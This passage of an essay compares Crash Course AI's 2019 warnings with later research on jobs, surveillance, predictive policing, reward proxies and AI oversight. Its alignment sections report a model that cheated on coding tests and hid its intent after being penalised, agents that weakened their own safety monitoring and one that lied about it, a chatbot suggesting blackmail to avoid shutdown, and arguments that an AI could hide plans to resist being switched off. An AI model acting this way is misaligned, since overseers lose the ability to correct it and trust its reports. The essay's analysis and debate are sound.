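For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 1% on either. Workers said that AI saved them about 3% of their time, which is too little to eliminate many jobs. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which sells AI, found no systematic rise in US unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence that employers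 were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

These results are compatible. A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, and an average over all ages would barely change.

All three studies describe the effects of AI much weaker than what companies could buy by the end of 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as making a game or an architectural design, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its previous model. Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects, and the test leaves out dealing with clients, which Jabrils expected people to keep doing. But freelancers compete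 on price, and an agent that can do two jobs in five could take a lot of their income.

### Will new jobs keep appearing?

A long historical record supports economists who expect workers to adjust. Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. When machines make something cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, and people are needed to provide them. Automating part of a job can also make the rest more valuable, as it did for accountants. Companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, which gives workers some time to retrain or retire.

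Others think this record may not predict what happens next, because every earlier machine left most kinds of work to people and AI may not. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can rise for years while AI takes over the simpler tasks, because the remaining ones still need people and the economy is growing. But if human abilities have an upper limit, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. New kinds of work don't help at that point, because AI can do those too.

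A common reply is that computing power will always be limited, so even if AI were better at everything, companies would use it where its lead was greatest and pay people to do the rest. Some customers will also prefer a human nurse or musician. These are good reasons to think jobs will exist, but weaker reasons to think they will pay well. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo models an economy with AGI where people can still find work, but nobody earns more than the cost of having a computer do the same job. In this model, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

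The two camps disagree mainly about how general AI will become. If it stays poor at large parts of most jobs, the spreadsheet is a fair precedent and the main problem is helping the people who lose out. If it can do nearly all of that work, Jabrils's remedy of learning how AI works won't be enough. Living standards would depend much more on who owned the computers and how governments taxed them.

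## The dangers the course names, compared with AI safety arguments

Crash Course AI deals mostly with the harm that companies and governments could do with the technology. In the last episode Jabrils discusses privacy, surveillance, policing, energy and bias, and most of those warnings have held up. Catastrophe comes up only in a joke in the first episode and a short passage in the fourteenth, about an AI that ends suffering by ending life. The passage is a good example of the alignment problem, but the writers' answer to it is weaker. They want people to check what AI does, and safety researchers doubt that people can keep doing this as systems become more capable.

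### Coupons, cameras and police patrols

Crash Course illustrates the threat to privacy with a famous story about the American retailer Target. The company worked out from a high school student's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her maternity coupons. Her family saw the coupons before she had told them she was pregnant.

The story is probably not true as told. It comes from a 2012 *New York Times Magazine* article by Charles Duhigg. Blattman (2012) quotes the article at length in *And here I waste all my time predicting outbreaks of violence*. An angry father took the coupons to a Target outside Minneapolis, where the manager apologised. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father admitted that his daughter was pregnant.

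Target did have a model for predicting pregnancy, which its statistician Andrew Pole described at a conference in 2010. But nobody has shown that the model picked this girl. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who founded the conference. Target knew that adverts for baby products could upset people, so it mixed them with adverts for unrelated products, and a father glancing at the mailer should have noticed nothing odd. The statistician Kaiser Fung said Target mixed the adverts because many of the women it targeted weren't pregnant. A company that sends out enough baby coupons will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance.

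The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* even changes the setting, placing the family in Atlanta in 2003, possibly because Duhigg's article also described an invented shopper from Atlanta. The warning holds without the anecdote, since Pole's model was real and used ordinary shopping records to guess something private.

Jabrils also asks whether governments should track people with facial recognition at intersections. In January 2020, less than a month after the episode came out, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because software had wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. US government tests published in December 2019 found that many such programs misidentified Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones.

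Jabrils imagines an AI that has learned that people who go out late are more likely to commit crimes, and asks whether it should call the police when he leaves home for cookie dough. Crash Course's *Algorithmic Bias and Fairness* (2019) gives the real example of PredPol, a program police used to decide where to patrol. More patrols in a neighbourhood led to more arrests there, and those arrests were added to the data, so the program directed even more police to the area.

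Jabrils says PredPol predicted drug crime, which seems to be a mix-up. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug data from Oakland. In their simulation, the algorithm targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was similar. PredPol said it didn't predict drug crimes. But in 2021 the news site The Markup examined 5.9 million of PredPol's real predictions and found that they fell most heavily on poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. The evidence for unequal targeting is better than the evidence for the feedback loop.

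The course spends two sentences on energy and gives no figures, saying only that AI can have a "substantial carbon footprint". The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI.

Jabrils was also right that few laws covered any of this in 2019. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans using a profile alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, which would probably cover the cookie-dough case. It doesn't ban forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

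### Essay graders and the alignment problem

The episode on bias lists five ways an algorithm can go wrong:

- Its training data can reflect prejudice in society, such as pictures of nurses that mostly show women.
- The data can contain too few examples of some groups.
- The thing that matters can be hard to put into numbers.
- The algorithm's decisions can shape the data it gets next, as with PredPol.
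- People can corrupt the data on purpose, as Twitter users did in 2016 when they got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

Jabrils uses software that grades essays for exams such as the GRE, a test for admission to American graduate schools, to illustrate the problem of hard-to-measure qualities. Good writing involves clarity, structure and creativity, which are hard for a computer to measure, so the software looked at sentence length, vocabulary and grammar instead. Each of these is a *proxy measure*, something easy to measure that stands in for what people want.

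Proxies like these work fairly well while students are trying to write a good essay, because good writers tend to know more words and can control longer sentences. They stop working when somebody writes for the software. Students from MIT built a program that produced nonsense essays, and the grading software scored the essays highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Jabrils blames the training data, but more essays of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because few students hand in fluent nonsense and the software wasn't checking whether an essay made sense.

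Alignment has the same structure, with the AI in the student's place. Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they reward something they can measure, such as a passed software test or a good rating from a person. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, so the model may learn to tamper with the test or flatter the rater if that is the easiest way to earn it.

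Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a clear case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat on the tests, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. The researchers penalised it for writing such thoughts, which made their absence a proxy for honest work, and the model learned to leave them out while it continued to cheat.

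Human checking can catch some of this. On the GRE, a trained person also read each essay, and if that person disagreed widely with the software, a second person read it too. That works because anyone can recognise nonsense. It would work less well for a proof or a large computer program that the reader couldn't follow.

### Siri and the end of suffering

The opening episode lists hopes and fears about AI, from safer roads to mass surveillance, lost jobs and killer robots. Then, in the course's first passage on catastrophe, Jabrils asks Siri whether AI is going to kill us all. Siri doesn't understand the question, and Crash Course concludes that "those are still distant futures".

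This was fair as a point about timing, because Siri was no threat to anybody in 2019. But a weak assistant's harmlessness is no evidence about what a much stronger system would do. Conversation is also a poor test of danger. Any leading chatbot of 2026 can discuss the question at length, but that ability doesn't make it lethal. "Those" also includes surveillance, which the last episode treats as a problem people already face.

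Crash Course's episode on human-AI teams has a more useful passage, about the AI built to minimise suffering. Philosophers have taken the idea seriously for decades. In 1958 R. N. Smart used it against the theory that morality is only about reducing suffering. He argued that a ruler who believed this, and had a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly, would have a duty to use it.

The AI in the story makes no error of logic. Suppose its objective is to minimize *S*, the total suffering in the world. *S* can't go below zero. It is always above zero in a world with billions of people and animals, but exactly zero in a world without life, so extinction meets the objective perfectly. The programmers wanted people to live with less pain, but their formula assigns no value to being alive.

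The programmers could add a rule against killing, but the AI might then sedate everyone, which also brings *S* close to zero. If they forbid sedation, it could prevent all births and wait for everyone alive to die. They could reward happiness as well as penalising suffering, but then a drug that kept everyone in permanent bliss might score higher than any life people would choose for themselves. Each fix rules out one bad plan, and the programmers have to think of the next one before the AI does. Researchers still don't have a general solution, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on how to specify what a system is for.

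Jabrils introduces the story by saying that AI doesn't understand the moral implications of its decisions. This is less true now. A current chatbot asked to reduce suffering is very unlikely to propose extinction, because it has learned from human writing what people mean by that request. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an introduction to alignment, compares AI to a genie who grants wishes too literally, but the comparison is weaker for systems that understand requests this well. Safety researchers now worry more about a system that knows what people want but pursues something else because that is what training rewarded.

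### Could people stop it?

The writers answer that humans may want to "moderate and filter AI actions". For this to work, people have to notice a bad plan and the AI has to let them stop it. The suffering minimiser would have a reason to prevent both, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. If its operators switched it off, suffering would continue, so hiding the plan until they could no longer interfere would serve its objective.

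The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general argument in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. Resources and control over one's surroundings are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI that plans ahead would have a reason to gain power and keep it. Plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can be terrible, but a reactor doesn't try to outwit the people containing it, as such an AI might.

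Carlsmith's argument applies to an AI that pursues its goals strategically over long periods, and it is uncertain how often training will produce one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the possibility. According to ASIS International's summary, loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The experts judged that current systems couldn't yet cause this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

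Some evidence has come from ordinary use. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job, but it had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that an agent can interfere with the filter people rely on even if it has no larger plan, though they fall well short of an AI seeking power.

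### The case for putting present harms first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people who make the usual safety argument give up on oversight too early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that people can limit a system's access, monitor it with other software, and install automatic cut-offs, and so control it without perfecting its goals. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid agents they can't control.

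Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that disastrously misreads instructions, because it would fail at small jobs first. A hospital testing the suffering minimiser, for example, would presumably notice if it recommended killing patients. They think bias, job losses, unreliable software and the concentration of power are better-supported dangers. Some proposed defences against superintelligence, such as letting only a few licensed companies build advanced models, could concentrate power further.

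Newport objects in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that writers on existential risk began by asking what would happen if a rogue AI existed, but after ChatGPT many of them came to expect one. This is a good objection to anyone who offers the suffering minimiser as a forecast. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which is about what would follow if developers built such systems, and several companies are openly trying to build very capable agents.

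Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, also raised a practical complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). She said that money flowing to opposing camps had polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. The newspaper also reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Experts who hold that view could still be substantially concerned about later dangers. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5%.

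The main disagreement about oversight is whether dangerous failures will become visible while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually will. Safety researchers reply that a system able to recognise a test could behave well until it had real power. Bengio's group reported that some models already behave differently when tested.

Bengio's report partly supports each side. If current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape control, Narayanan and Kapoor's methods may be enough for now. But success with systems that couldn't have escaped anyway is not good evidence that the same methods will be enough for stronger ones.

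### What Crash Course and Hank Green said later

Crash Course gave the subject far more time in *Futures of AI*, a 2025 mini-series made without Jabrils. In its description of the episode *The Alignment Problem Explained*, Crash Course asks whether a robot devoted to a good cause could destroy the world and answers, "Well, maybe." Jabrils told nearly the same story in 2019. Misalignment and rogue AI take up nearly six of the episode's twelve minutes, according to the chapter times in ASTROCOHORS CLUB's *The Alignment Problem Explained* (2025), a repost of the description. The episode then makes a case for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a grave danger before they have proof of it. The previous episode, *How close is the worst case scenario?*, has a chapter on superintelligence.

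The position of Hank Green, who co-founded Crash Course, is less clear. In 2025 he hosted *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode of his other channel, SciShow. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, paid for it. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) attacked the video as an advertisement that distracted viewers from real harms and helped big AI companies. The essay fairly criticizes the sponsorship and Green's omission of the word "extinction" when he read a well-known statement on AI risk. But it wrongly denies that several Nobel laureates signed that statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both did, though they won their prizes a year later.

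The sponsored video is not a reliable guide to Green's own opinion. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2026 that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of views, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He called himself very optimistic and the technology "very weird". *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he apologised in August 2026 for relying too heavily on ChatGPT to research his videos. He said he was "not a pure AI-hater", and that his concerns included the economic power of AI companies and the risk to the climate. Both concerns are closer to the dangers in the 2019 course than to those in the SciShow episode.

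### Is an educated public enough?

Jabrils ends the course by saying that the most important thing people can do is to "be educated and involved in AI as the field changes". He gives viewers questions to ask about any new system: where the data came from, whether people want AI's help with the task at all, whether AI is the right tool, what privacy they are giving up, and whether anyone is auditing the model. Last, he raises the alignment problem in plain words by asking whether the AI is "really doing what the developers hoped it would".

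Los Angeles is an example of what such questions can achieve. Local campaigners challenged the police over PredPol for years, and in 2019 the department's inspector general couldn't establish whether the software reduced crime. The department stopped using it in April 2020, although it gave cost as the reason.

The same questions are harder to answer about the most capable models. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes in its summary of Bengio's report that developers often keep key information to themselves, and that tests before release don't always predict how a system will behave in use. A viewer can find out that somebody audited a model without knowing whether the audit was any good. Knowing about AI also doesn't reliably protect people from trusting it too much. Green had been making videos about its risks for months before he decided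 that he was relying on it too much.

Safety campaigners also believe in public education, but they want it to produce laws. ControlAI's own videos received just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while the SciShow episode got 1.8 million. Teaching through popular video has its own proxy problem, because the platform rewards views. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, told an audience of creators about one that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views.

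In the episode on bias, Jabrils says that some people want a stronger remedy, which is to test algorithms as thoroughly as medicines. Patients don't need to understand chemistry to take a pill safely, because a regulator has seen the trial results and can keep the drug off the market. Jabrils adds that there was "nothing like that in the works yet" and it might take some time. Narayanan and Kapoor would also like more transparency from developers, but they are wary of giving anyone the power to decide who may build advanced AI. Many safety researchers think that audits come too late to help if the auditor can't stop a dangerous model.
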